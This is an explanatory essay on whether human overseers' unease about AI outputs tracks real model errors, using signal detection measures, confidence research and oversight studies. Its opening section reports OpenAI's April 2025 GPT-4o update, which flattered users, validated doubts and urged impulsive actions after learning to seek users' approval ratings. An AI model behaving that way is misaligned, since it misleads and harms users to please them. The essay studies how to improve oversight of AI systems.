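# When an overseer's vague sense that something is off tracks real model error

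## What is an overseer's sense that something is off?

An overseer is a person who checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it, and who can accept the output, reject it or escalate it to someone else. Examples include a radiologist looking over a scan that software has already marked, a programmer reading generated code, and a company's staff trying out a new model before its release. Overseers sometimes feel that an output is wrong but cannot say why. This feeling might be an early sign of a real fault, or it might be noise. Psychologists have long studied how people sense mistakes in their own answers, but there is much less research on how people sense mistakes in a machine's answers.

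### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained about the flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the example of a user who jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, to which ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. AI researchers call the fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

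OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, describes the company's review process. Before a launch, staff run the candidate model through safety tests and offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. They also run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and habits of use. Experienced employees spend time talking to the model too, which the company calls a "vibe check". For the April update, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the A/B users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway. It later called that decision wrong and wrote that the testers "were picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics."

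The numbers may not have shown the fault because the A/B test relied on users' approval, which the model had learned to seek. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this addition, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check.

OpenAI promised to treat faults of behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and add tests for sycophancy, which its pre-launch checks had lacked. By August it was using such tests to measure what a few testers had felt in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5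 chat model on an offline evaluation, where lower is better.

This one launch is very weak evidence that testers' unease is reliable, though it is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI should have trusted its testers in this case. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) drew roughly that lesson in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, writing that the biggest miss appeared to be letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI agreed with much of this judgment.

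The April remark is hard to assess mainly because nobody has published how often the testers felt the same about sound models. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and its experts try every new model before launch. People get used to a model's manner, and any change may grate. If a tester finds nearly every candidate slightly off, the April remark was useless as a warning, even though it was true, because the tester would probably have made it about a sound model too. Testers may also fail to notice a flawed model. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, included it when he complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Neither they nor OpenAI report whether the testers had felt anything amiss with that version. If the testers noticed nothing,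 they missed the problem in March before sensing it in April.

It is also unclear what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so they may have been describing sycophancy in other words. But "slightly off" is vague enough to fit almost any fault found later, so the testers would have looked just as prescient if the update had turned out to be cold or evasive.

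Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account of this point in an article that first appeared in *The New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the update felt off, and that it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the testers had stated a reason for their concern, and the episode is mostly about a company overruling an argument. The public record does not settle which account is correct. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter statement, did not mention the testers.

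Informal testing of this kind is common well beyond OpenAI. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical people. Of these, 82% had "vibe-tested" a model (judged it by trying their own prompts or tasks), and 86% had met a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of teams that build products on language models, describes teams using vibe checks to decide what their structured evaluations should look for. One participant who scored outputs systematically still said that the result was "based on vibes". Both works document people's use of impressions, but neither checked those impressions against a record of which outputs were wrong. Many of the impressions also concern something other than error,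 such as whether a model suits a person's way of working.

### The overseer's task

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. On this definition, a user who happens to notice a mistake is not yet providing oversight, because someone has to assign them the role and give them the means to act.

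Monitoring, on this account, is a signal detection problem. The overseer picks up cues, such as a broken rule of the field or a mismatch with an outside benchmark, and accumulates evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. This can fail because the cue is hidden or because the overseer misses or misreads it. Unease may arise when the overseer has noticed a cue but cannot yet tell what it means. This hypothesis would explain why unease might carry information that the overseer cannot put into words.

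The overseer makes two kinds of judgment. A first-order judgment is about the thing itself, as when a diner looks down the prices on a restaurant bill and decides that the total is correct. A second-order judgment is about how likely the first judgment is to be right. The diner may wonder this after adding the figures quickly and in bad light. People can express a second-order judgment as a percentage, as "fairly sure", or as a nagging wish to add the column again. Fleming and Lau (2014) make the same distinction in *How to measure metacognition*. Type 1 performance is how well a person discriminates states of the world, and type 2 performance is how well the person's confidence separates their own correct responses from their incorrect ones.

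Unease about an output is easy to confuse with unease about one's verdict on it, because the two often coincide. An overseer who accepts an output and then feels uneasy doubts both, since the verdict is wrong exactly when the output is. After a rejection, the two kinds of unease have different implications. An overseer who has rejected a generated diagnosis and is still uneasy about the diagnosis agrees with the verdict, while one who is uneasy about the rejection suspects that the diagnosis was right. A researcher who records only "the participant felt uneasy" cannot distinguish these cases, and would count the same feeling as evidence for opposite conclusions.

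### What the feeling is about

An overseer's unease can be about the output, their own verdict on it, or their fitness to judge it. Take an editor who checks an AI translation of a German contract. The editor may feel that one clause reads wrongly. They may have approved the clause but keep wondering whether they checked it carefully enough. Or they may realise that their German is too weak for legal prose, so any verdict they give on this contract is worth little. The sensible response is to look harder at the clause in the first case, repeat the check in the second, and give the contract to a legal translator in the third.

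Research on confidence gives some support for keeping these apart. *The future of metacognition research*, a review of the field, distinguishes local judgments, about a single answer, from global ones, about one's performance or ability in general. A student's confidence in one exam answer can feed into an estimate of how the whole exam went, which can feed into an estimate of their academic aptitude. Otomo and Kawachi (2026) compared local and global judgments in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*. Their 26 participants had to detect a higher-contrast patch among six striped patches, and rated their confidence either before or after the task, for one trial or for a run of five. When participants rated an answer they had just given, their confidence rose and fell with their accuracy. The link was weaker when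 they looked back over five trials, and too weak to be statistically significant when they predicted their performance. In every condition, though, participants who were more confident on average also tended to be more accurate. A person may know roughly how good they are at a task without being able to predict which attempts will fail. But a run of five trials is only a rough stand-in for fitness to judge, and the participants were judging their own perception, so the experiment does not show how well anyone senses faults in an AI's work.

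Philosophers disagree about whether felt uncertainty is second-order, meaning that it involves an appraisal of one's own thinking. Peter Carruthers and others hold that it comes solely from first-order estimates of how likely something is. *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* argues against this, partly on the ground that people's feelings of certainty vary in ways that their probability estimates do not. On either view, an overseer can ask whether the feeling occurs more often when something is wrong. Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive feelings*, add that such feelings are appraisals that also prompt action. For an overseer the action might be a second look, so unease could be useful even if it never led to a verdict.

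Unease can resemble a stated objection, but an objection names a fault, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. A colleague can check it without knowing anything about the person who raised it. Unease often becomes an objection once the overseer looks again, and from then on the objection's validity depends on the evidence for it.

General distrust of AI is a standing attitude that applies to right and wrong outputs alike. Someone who distrusts every output will have suspected every error, but also every correct output, so their suspicion doesn't help tell the two apart. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists extreme aversion to algorithms as a bias that can lead a person to overturn an answer they and the AI had both given, whether that answer was wrong or right.

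Moral discomfort is harder to separate. A loan model may predict defaults accurately and still treat some applicants unfairly, and an overseer may feel uneasy about its output without thinking it inaccurate. Gaube and colleagues list detecting inaccurate outputs and making normative judgments about justice and fairness as different parts of oversight. Both matter, but an output is wrong only relative to a standard, and that standard has to be set before anyone can ask whether unease tracks departures from it. In the GPT-4o case, the standard was OpenAI's published rules for its models, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

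### What tracking requires

For unease to track error, it must occur more often, or more strongly, with wrong outputs than with right ones. Sensitivity is how well unease separates right from wrong, whether in a model's outputs or in the overseer's own verdicts. The GPT-4o story doesn't show how sensitive the feeling was, because it covers one faulty model and no sound ones.

Unease must also carry information beyond the overseer's explicit verdict. Suppose an overseer reads a hundred outputs, rejects twenty, and feels uneasy about exactly those twenty. The unease may correlate well with error, but it adds no information to the verdicts. Now suppose the overseer also feels uneasy about some of the eighty accepted outputs. If the errors among those eighty are concentrated in the outputs that caused unease, the feeling provides information that the verdicts don't.

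Calibration is a different property. It measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. An overseer who says "80% sure" every time and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help find the mistakes. An overseer who is far too doubtful about every verdict, but slightly more doubtful about the wrong ones, is badly calibrated yet more useful for finding mistakes. Fleming and Lau warn that researchers often conflate the two properties, and they describe formal measures that separate them.

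How useful a flag is also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong. When errors are rare, even a feeling that arises more often for wrong outputs will still arise mostly for right ones, because there are so many more of them. Something similar happened in one of the seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Medical professionals judged whether images from inside the small bowel showed inflammatory lesions, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, then made a final decision. By the published counts, when they and the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer more often if the AI was wrong (about 85% of cases) than if it was right (about 66%). But the AI was right in most of the disagreements, 534 against 397, so the clinicians overrode it correctly 336 times and wrongly 350 times. These were explicit decisions, and nobody recorded what the clinicians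 felt, but the same arithmetic would apply to their unease.

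## How can we measure whether the feeling tracks error?

An overseer may miss errors because right and wrong outputs look alike to them, or because they are reluctant to object. Counting their mistakes doesn't distinguish these causes. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, such as whether a scan shows disease, does so by separating sensitivity to errors from response bias, which is how ready people are to report an error on given evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for human oversight. It argues that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. An overseer with poor sensitivity may need better tools or training, while one who senses errors but seldom reports them may only need different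 instructions.

The framework is easy to apply to inaccuracy, but applying it to unfairness requires someone to choose a standard first, as Langer and colleagues point out. Some faults also can't be found in any single output. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI system that scores job applicants from their interviews. Its overseer has to assess individual scores, but also whether the system works properly across the whole group and whether it discriminates, for instance against non-native English speakers. An overseer who only counted right and wrong scores could miss a bias that appears only when groups are compared.

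### Accepting and rejecting outputs

Suppose an overseer reads 1,200 outputs, of which 200 are wrong and 1,000 are right. The overseer rejects 100 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. The hit rate is 100 out of 200, or 0.50, and the false-alarm rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 0.10.

The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The overseer rejects an output when the evidence passes a cut-off, the criterion. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the standard formulas for d′ and the criterion c:

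d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28, this overseer has a d′ of 1.28 and a criterion of 0.64. A d′ of 0 would mean the overseer did no better than chance. The positive criterion means the overseer leans towards accepting.

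*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts corrected errors as hits and altered true statements as false alarms when people check AI-assisted work. A short test may contain only three errors, and a person who catches all three has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, which gives 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) assigns the labels differently. Among cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, it counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A person could therefore get a high hit rate by accepting all advice.

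*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) illustrates why d′ and the criterion need to be measured separately. In its experiment, 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had one of four kinds of help from an AI whose answers were right 70% of the time. Participants who saw an answer recommended by the AI needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those working alone. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so accuracy figures alone would have hidden this shift. When the AI helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer, their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. However, a hit in this experiment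 was a theme correctly found, so d′ measured how well people did the task rather than how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

### Applying the theory to the verdicts

Now take only the 1,000 outputs the overseer accepted. For these, a wrong output means a wrong verdict. Suppose the overseer also noted whether each one left them uneasy.

| | Uneasy | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 40 | 60 | 100 |
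| Right output | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The overseer felt uneasy about 40 of the 100 wrong outputs, a hit rate of 0.40, and about 90 of the 900 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, meaning unease is four times as common with wrong outputs as with right ones. Fleming and Lau use the opposite convention, counting high confidence in a correct verdict as a type-2 hit. Their convention gives a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60 for the same table, but the measure of sensitivity described below is the same.

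An overseer would probably rather know how likely an output is to be wrong when it makes them uneasy. Of the 130 outputs that caused unease, 40 (31%) were wrong, compared with 60 of the 870 that didn't (6.9%). The base rate among accepted outputs was 10%, so an output that caused unease was roughly three times as likely to be wrong as the average accepted output. But more than two thirds of the outputs that caused unease were fine, and most of the errors caused none. If only 1% of accepted outputs were wrong and the likelihood ratio were still 4, only about 4% of the outputs that caused unease would be wrong.

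AUROC2 summarises sensitivity without depending on the base rate. Pairing every wrong output with every right one gives 90,000 pairs. In 36% of them only the wrong output caused unease, in 6% only the right one did, and in the other 58% the overseer felt the same about both. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC2 of 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65. With a single yes-or-no rating, adding 1 to the hit rate, subtracting the false-alarm rate and halving the result gives the same score. A score of 0.5 would mean that unease carried no information, and a score of 1 that it separated wrong outputs from right ones perfectly.

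The gamma correlation, a common measure in research on memory, uses the same pairs but discards the ties. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023) define it in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy* as the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total of the two. For this table that is (36 − 6) / (36 + 6), or 0.71. The AUROC2 for the same table is 0.65, and the ordinary correlation between unease and error, known as phi, is only 0.27. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC2 but 0 for gamma and phi. A reader comparing a gamma of 0.71 for one group of overseers with an AUROC2 of 0.65 for another might think the first group was better, even though the two groups could have identical data.

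### Graded unease and the type-2 ROC curve

People can usually say how uneasy they felt. Suppose the overseer felt strong unease in the 130 uneasy cases, and also felt faint unease about some of the outputs in the calm column.

| | Strong unease | Faint unease | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Right output | 90 | 135 | 675 |

If only strong unease counts, the hit and false-alarm rates are still 0.40 and 0.10. If any unease counts, they rise to 0.65 and 0.25. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each possible cut-off produces the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and AUROC2 is the area under it. Both tables describe the same feelings, but the three-level ratings raise the area from 0.65 to 0.72 because they keep the information in faint unease that the yes-or-no ratings discarded. Gamma falls from 0.71 to 0.66 because some pairs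 that used to be ties now count, and the overseer's feelings order these pairs less well.

The curve also separates how well overseers sense errors from how readily they report unease. For example, two overseers might sense the same things, but one reports only strong unease while the other reports every faint doubt. The first reports unease about 13% of accepted outputs, and 31% of those are wrong. The second reports unease about 29%, and 22% of those are wrong. Both overseers lie on the same curve, so they are equally good at sensing errors, although a manager might conclude from these figures that the first has better instincts.

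Fleming and Lau advise against putting the hit and false-alarm rates of unease into the formula for d′. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal spread, but the overseer's verdict splits each curve at the criterion, so the accepted outputs no longer form bell curves. Fleming and Lau prefer AUROC2 to the correlations gamma and phi, partly because a person's readiness to express confidence can distort both. In the extreme case, someone too modest ever to claim high confidence would appear to have no insight.

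Measuring calibration requires the overseer to express the feeling as a probability. Suppose the overseer gives each calm output a 95% chance of being right and each uneasy one a 20% chance. The first figure is close to the true 93%, but the second is far too low, since 69% of the uneasy outputs are right. The Brier score measures this kind of error as the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and this overseer's is 0.115. Someone who ignored unease and said 90% every time would score 0.090. With the correct figures of 93% and 69%, the same feelings would score 0.084. In this example the unease contains useful information, but overreacting to it is worse than ignoring it. An employer who knew the true percentages could fix the overseer's calibration by correcting the numbers, but that would not improve sensitivity, which is how well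 the feelings separate right outputs from wrong ones.

### Unease after acceptance

The example has so far left out the 200 rejected outputs. Studies of confidence often pool all of a person's verdicts, but pooling an overseer's verdicts can be seriously misleading, because a rejected output has already been stopped, while a wrong output that the overseer accepts goes on to do harm unless something prompts a second look.

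Pooling acceptances and rejections can also make unease look informative when it isn't. Suppose an overseer is uneasy about 10% of acceptances and half of rejections, whether or not the output is right. Unease then doesn't predict error within either kind of verdict. But in the example, half of the rejections are mistaken and only a tenth of the acceptances are. Across all 1,200 verdicts, the overseer would be uneasy about 30% of the wrong verdicts and 14% of the right ones, for an AUROC2 of 0.58. The score is above chance only because the overseer is both uneasy and mistaken more often when rejecting.

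Maniscalco and Lau describe response-specific measures, which analyse confidence separately for each kind of verdict. They developed them for laboratory tasks in which people report whether a signal was present, because the mind may handle "present" and "absent" differently. For an overseer, the acceptance-specific measure compares unease about wrongly accepted outputs with unease about rightly accepted ones, as the table of 1,000 outputs does. Every output in the table received the same verdict, so this comparison also meets the requirement that unease should add something to the explicit verdict.

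### Allowing for skill at the task

AUROC2 tends to rise with first-order skill, even if people are no better at monitoring themselves, so it can mislead researchers who compare people or tasks. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone performing at chance. Half of that person's answers are right, but only by luck, so the person has no basis for being more confident in them than in the wrong ones. With more skill, more of the right answers rest on strong evidence, so confidence can track whether an answer is right. Signal detection theory provides an exact formula for the link between first-order skill and AUROC2.

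Better evidence can make unease track error more closely even when an overseer's self-monitoring is already perfect. An ideal overseer bases both verdicts and unease on the same evidence, with nothing lost in between. In the running example, with a d′ of 1.28 and the criterion above, an ideal overseer who was uneasy about 10% of the rightly accepted outputs would be uneasy about 31% of the wrongly accepted ones. An ideal overseer with twice the sensitivity, a d′ of 2.56, would reject 90% of wrong outputs instead of 50%, with the same share of false alarms. If this overseer were also uneasy about 10% of the rightly accepted outputs, they would be uneasy about 54% of the wrongly accepted ones.

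Meta-d′ is meant to allow for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. The overseer in the example was uneasy about 40% of the wrongly accepted outputs, more than the ideal 31%. An ideal overseer would need a d′ of about 1.53 to reach 40%, so that is the acceptance-specific meta-d′. Researchers usually divide meta-d′ by d′, which here gives a ratio of 1.2. According to Fleming and Lau, a ratio of 1 is the theoretical ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person judged their confidence.

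A ratio above 1 could mean that the overseer had information that did not go into the verdict, perhaps because they noticed something just after accepting. But Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns against automatically reading a high ratio as a gain in information, or a low one as a loss. Mixing easy and hard cases can inflate the ratio, and any real stream of AI outputs contains both.

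Rahnev tested 17 measures on six large sets of data from perceptual tasks. To check that the measures captured insight, he corrupted a small share of the ratings by lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. Every measure fell. In one data set, corrupting 2% of the trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. He then compared scores on hard and easy versions of the same task. The scores differed by 2.29 standard deviations for AUROC2, 2.47 for meta-d′ and 2.95 for gamma, none of which corrects for skill. The difference for the ratio meta-d′/d′ was −0.18, so dividing by d′ removes most of the dependence on skill but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, a common alternative, overcorrected more, at −0.58.

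The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, so Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy. It also rises somewhat when people use the upper part of the confidence scale. AUROC2, which in theory should be free of this bias, rises more. The ratio's instability over time is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to identify overseers with good instincts. When 70 people did the same task on six days, the agreement between their ratios on different days was only 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Uncorrected measures were more stable, but perhaps only because skill at the task is stable. Rahnev found no measure that clearly outperformed the ratio and keeps it as the default, preferably alongside others. Newer candidates include the measures that *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* demonstrates on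 a face-matching task.

Rausch and Zehetleitner examined a different weakness, the risk of finding effects that do not exist. They simulated 5,000 experiments by resampling 46 real data sets and assigned the simulated participants to groups at random, so any significant difference between groups was a false alarm. AUROC2, gamma and meta-d′ performed adequately. The plain ratio produced fewer false alarms than the nominal 5%, and taking its logarithm corrected this. The worst method, with a false-alarm rate far above that level, was a regression that pooled everyone's trials without letting the link between confidence and accuracy vary from person to person. Researchers who analyse the logs of a real review team might well choose such a regression, since each overseer may have handled only a few wrong outputs.

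Response-specific scores usually assume that right and wrong outputs produce evidence of equal spread. But AI errors may range from the absurd to the nearly invisible, which would make the evidence from wrong outputs vary more. Maniscalco and Lau show that unequal spread can produce the same data as a real difference in insight between the two kinds of verdict. On his web page *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal spread unless researchers can estimate it without using the confidence ratings, for example by varying how often each kind of case appears. For most studies of overseers, the hit and false-alarm rates of unease after acceptance, together with AUROC2, are probably the safest figures to report. The ratio is most useful when comparing people or tasks that differ in difficulty.

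### What a good study would record

In a study, overseers should rate their unease about every output on a scale with several levels. Fleming and Lau note that a single overall rating cannot separate bias from sensitivity, and an overseer's remark that a whole system "feels off" has the same limitation. Overseers should give each rating before looking anything up, because finding a fault will change the feeling. They should also record an explicit verdict and say whether their unease concerns the output or the verdict. Someone who does not know the ratings should then establish which outputs were wrong.

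Measuring the hit rate, the share of all errors that made the overseer uneasy, also requires checking outputs that caused no unease. If a company investigates only the 130 outputs that made its overseer uneasy, it finds that 40 of them, or 31%, contain errors. It cannot calculate the hit rate because it doesn't know about the 60 errors among the other 870 outputs. Checking all 870 might be impractical, but a random tenth of them would contain about six errors, enough for a rough estimate of the total. The precision of the hit rate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of outputs. Even with 100 errors, a measured hit rate of 0.40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, 1,000 outputs would contain only ten errors, too few to estimate the hit rate with much precision.

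*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that became less and less reliable. They knew the correct answers and collected a verdict and a confidence rating for every recording. Half of the participants also gave a verdict and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's recommendation. In that group, initial confidence fell from one block of recordings to the next, although unassisted accuracy did not significantly change. We can't tell from this fall in average confidence alone whether participants were less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their correct ones.

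The ratings were about the participants' own diagnoses, so measuring unease about the AI would have required another question, asked as soon as its recommendation appeared. The study would also have needed a different mix of right and wrong AI outputs. The AI made one mistake in the first block of ten recordings, too few to estimate each person's hit rate, and was wrong about all ten in the last block, which left no right outputs from which to estimate false alarms. Forty trials per person is also well below Rahnev's recommended minimum of 100.

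Regulation may create a demand for larger studies. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes detecting anomalies and overriding outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of testing this. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists, or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect erroneous outputs. The checklist is cheap, but oversight that does not work may still pass. The empirical test costs far more, its results may not carry over to another setting, and for a requirement such as fairness there may be no agreed answer to score the overseers against. Adding a rating of unease to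 such a test would cost little, since most of the expense is in collecting the overseers' verdicts and establishing the correct answers.

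## What produces a feeling of error, and how well does it track one's own mistakes?

Psychologists have mostly studied unease in people who have just answered a question themselves. They call it a feeling of error, a sense that one's reasoning or calculation has gone wrong, often before one can say where. An overseer may feel the same about their own verdict, but the output they are judging is a machine's work, so findings about people's own mistakes may apply to it only in part. The findings do suggest where the feeling comes from, which matters because unease caused by evidence of a mistake deserves more trust than unease caused by tiring small print.

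### Conflict and fluency

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues attribute the mistake to people reading "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1", which turns the puzzle into an easy subtraction.

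*Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) tested whether people notice the swap by comparing the bat-and-ball problem with a control problem that leaves out the tempting phrase. In the control, a magazine and a banana cost 2.90 together, the magazine costs 2, and the question is what the banana costs. People were less confident in their wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem than in their answer to the control.

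De Neys attributes the doubt to a conflict. The numbers bring "10 cents" to mind at once, but the person also has some grasp of what "more than" means, and the answer doesn't fit it. The mind registers the mismatch and confidence drops, even though the person hasn't worked out the right answer and couldn't name the rule they broke. If this is correct, people can have good grounds for unease that they cannot state. But the drop in confidence could have a simpler explanation. The bat-and-ball problem is harder to read than the control, and people may just be less sure of themselves on harder problems.

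Doubt can also depend on fluency, the ease with which an answer comes. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues study the feeling of rightness that accompanies a person's first, intuitive answer to a problem. They propose that an answer that comes quickly feels right, and that people give little further thought to an answer that feels right. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson et al., 2013) tested this on if-then inferences and base-rate problems. The speed of the first answer predicted how right it felt, and that feeling predicted how long people kept thinking and whether they changed their answer. But people probably do not just notice how long they took. *Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning* separates how easily an answer comes to mind from how long a person takes to give it, and reports that response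 speed does not affect the feeling.

Fluency is a poor guide to correctness when the wrong answer comes easily, as in the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who immediately thinks of "10 cents" may feel quite sure of it. Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini (2014), in *Feelings of error in reasoning*, note that earlier studies of the feeling of rightness found relatively little correspondence between confidence and accuracy. Smooth AI prose might give a reader similar false confidence.

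Early researchers thought that a monitor in the mind detected an error directly and set off the feeling. According to Fernandez Velasco and Loev, psychologists largely abandoned this view in the 1990s and came to see such feelings as inferences from cues such as fluency. These cues can mislead, as in a memory experiment they describe, where a vibration under the seat, too faint to notice, made people more likely to judge that they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. An overseer's unease could also have an irrelevant cause that the overseer has no way of knowing about.

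### Evidence that arrives after the decision

People who press the wrong key in a simple laboratory task often know it at once, without feedback. Conflict and fluency may contribute to this, but it is puzzling that someone can think "I was probably wrong" about an answer they chose a moment ago, since evidence against the answer should have kept them from choosing it.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, work through the puzzle with a person who must say whether something on a screen is moving left or right. The person's evidence is a single number, x. It averages +1 when the movement is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, but it varies from trial to trial. The person answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" if it is below. Suppose the spread of x is 1, so that the person is correct about 84% of the time. If the same number also determines confidence,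 then Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

Here |x| is the distance of the evidence from the decision boundary at zero. At a distance of 2 the person should be 98% sure, and at 0.3 only 65% sure. Confidence never falls below 50%, which it reaches when x is zero. So this person can feel that an answer was a guess, but never that it was probably wrong, because evidence that favoured "left" would have made them answer "left". Fleming and Daw call this a first-order model.

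The argument assumes that people give whichever answer they think is more likely to be right. An overseer who is reluctant to reject outputs might accept one they already believe is wrong, but that reluctance doesn't explain how people discover a mistake after making it.

The problem is worse in models where evidence builds up over time. In these models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a fixed boundary, then commits to an answer. At that moment the evidence is at the boundary whether the answer is right or wrong, so it provides almost no basis for being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues, in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, give this as the reason such models cannot account for people who recognise their own errors. The simulations in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making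 circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* support this explanation. When the simulated observer formed its confidence at the instant of choice, its meta-d′ was close to zero. Longer periods of gathering evidence after the choice generally gave higher values.

*A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence* (Pleskac and Busemeyer, 2007) presented an early version of a model that solves the problem by letting evidence keep accumulating after the choice. In Fleming and Daw's simpler version, the person receives one more piece of evidence after answering and adds it to the earlier evidence. Suppose the evidence at the time of choice is +0.3, and the person answers "right" with 65% confidence. If the late evidence is −1.0, the total becomes −0.7. Confidence in "right" falls to 20%, and the person now thinks the answer was probably wrong.

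People can gain evidence about an answer after giving it, even without looking again. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, point out that people are still processing some of what they saw when they commit to an answer, and that their memory of the scene lasts several seconds. The three experiments in *Post choice information integration* (2015) provide causal evidence that people use such information. Researchers manipulated how much perceptual information remained available after a choice, and this affected how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

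Desender and colleagues suggest that the mind may also draw on a signal of conflict between rival answers, the time the decision took, bodily sensations or something newly remembered. If so, conflict and fluency may be among the things people weigh after answering, and they do not compete with late evidence as explanations of unease. People may also weigh irrelevant things, such as the familiarity of the material.

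### Judging oneself as one would judge another person

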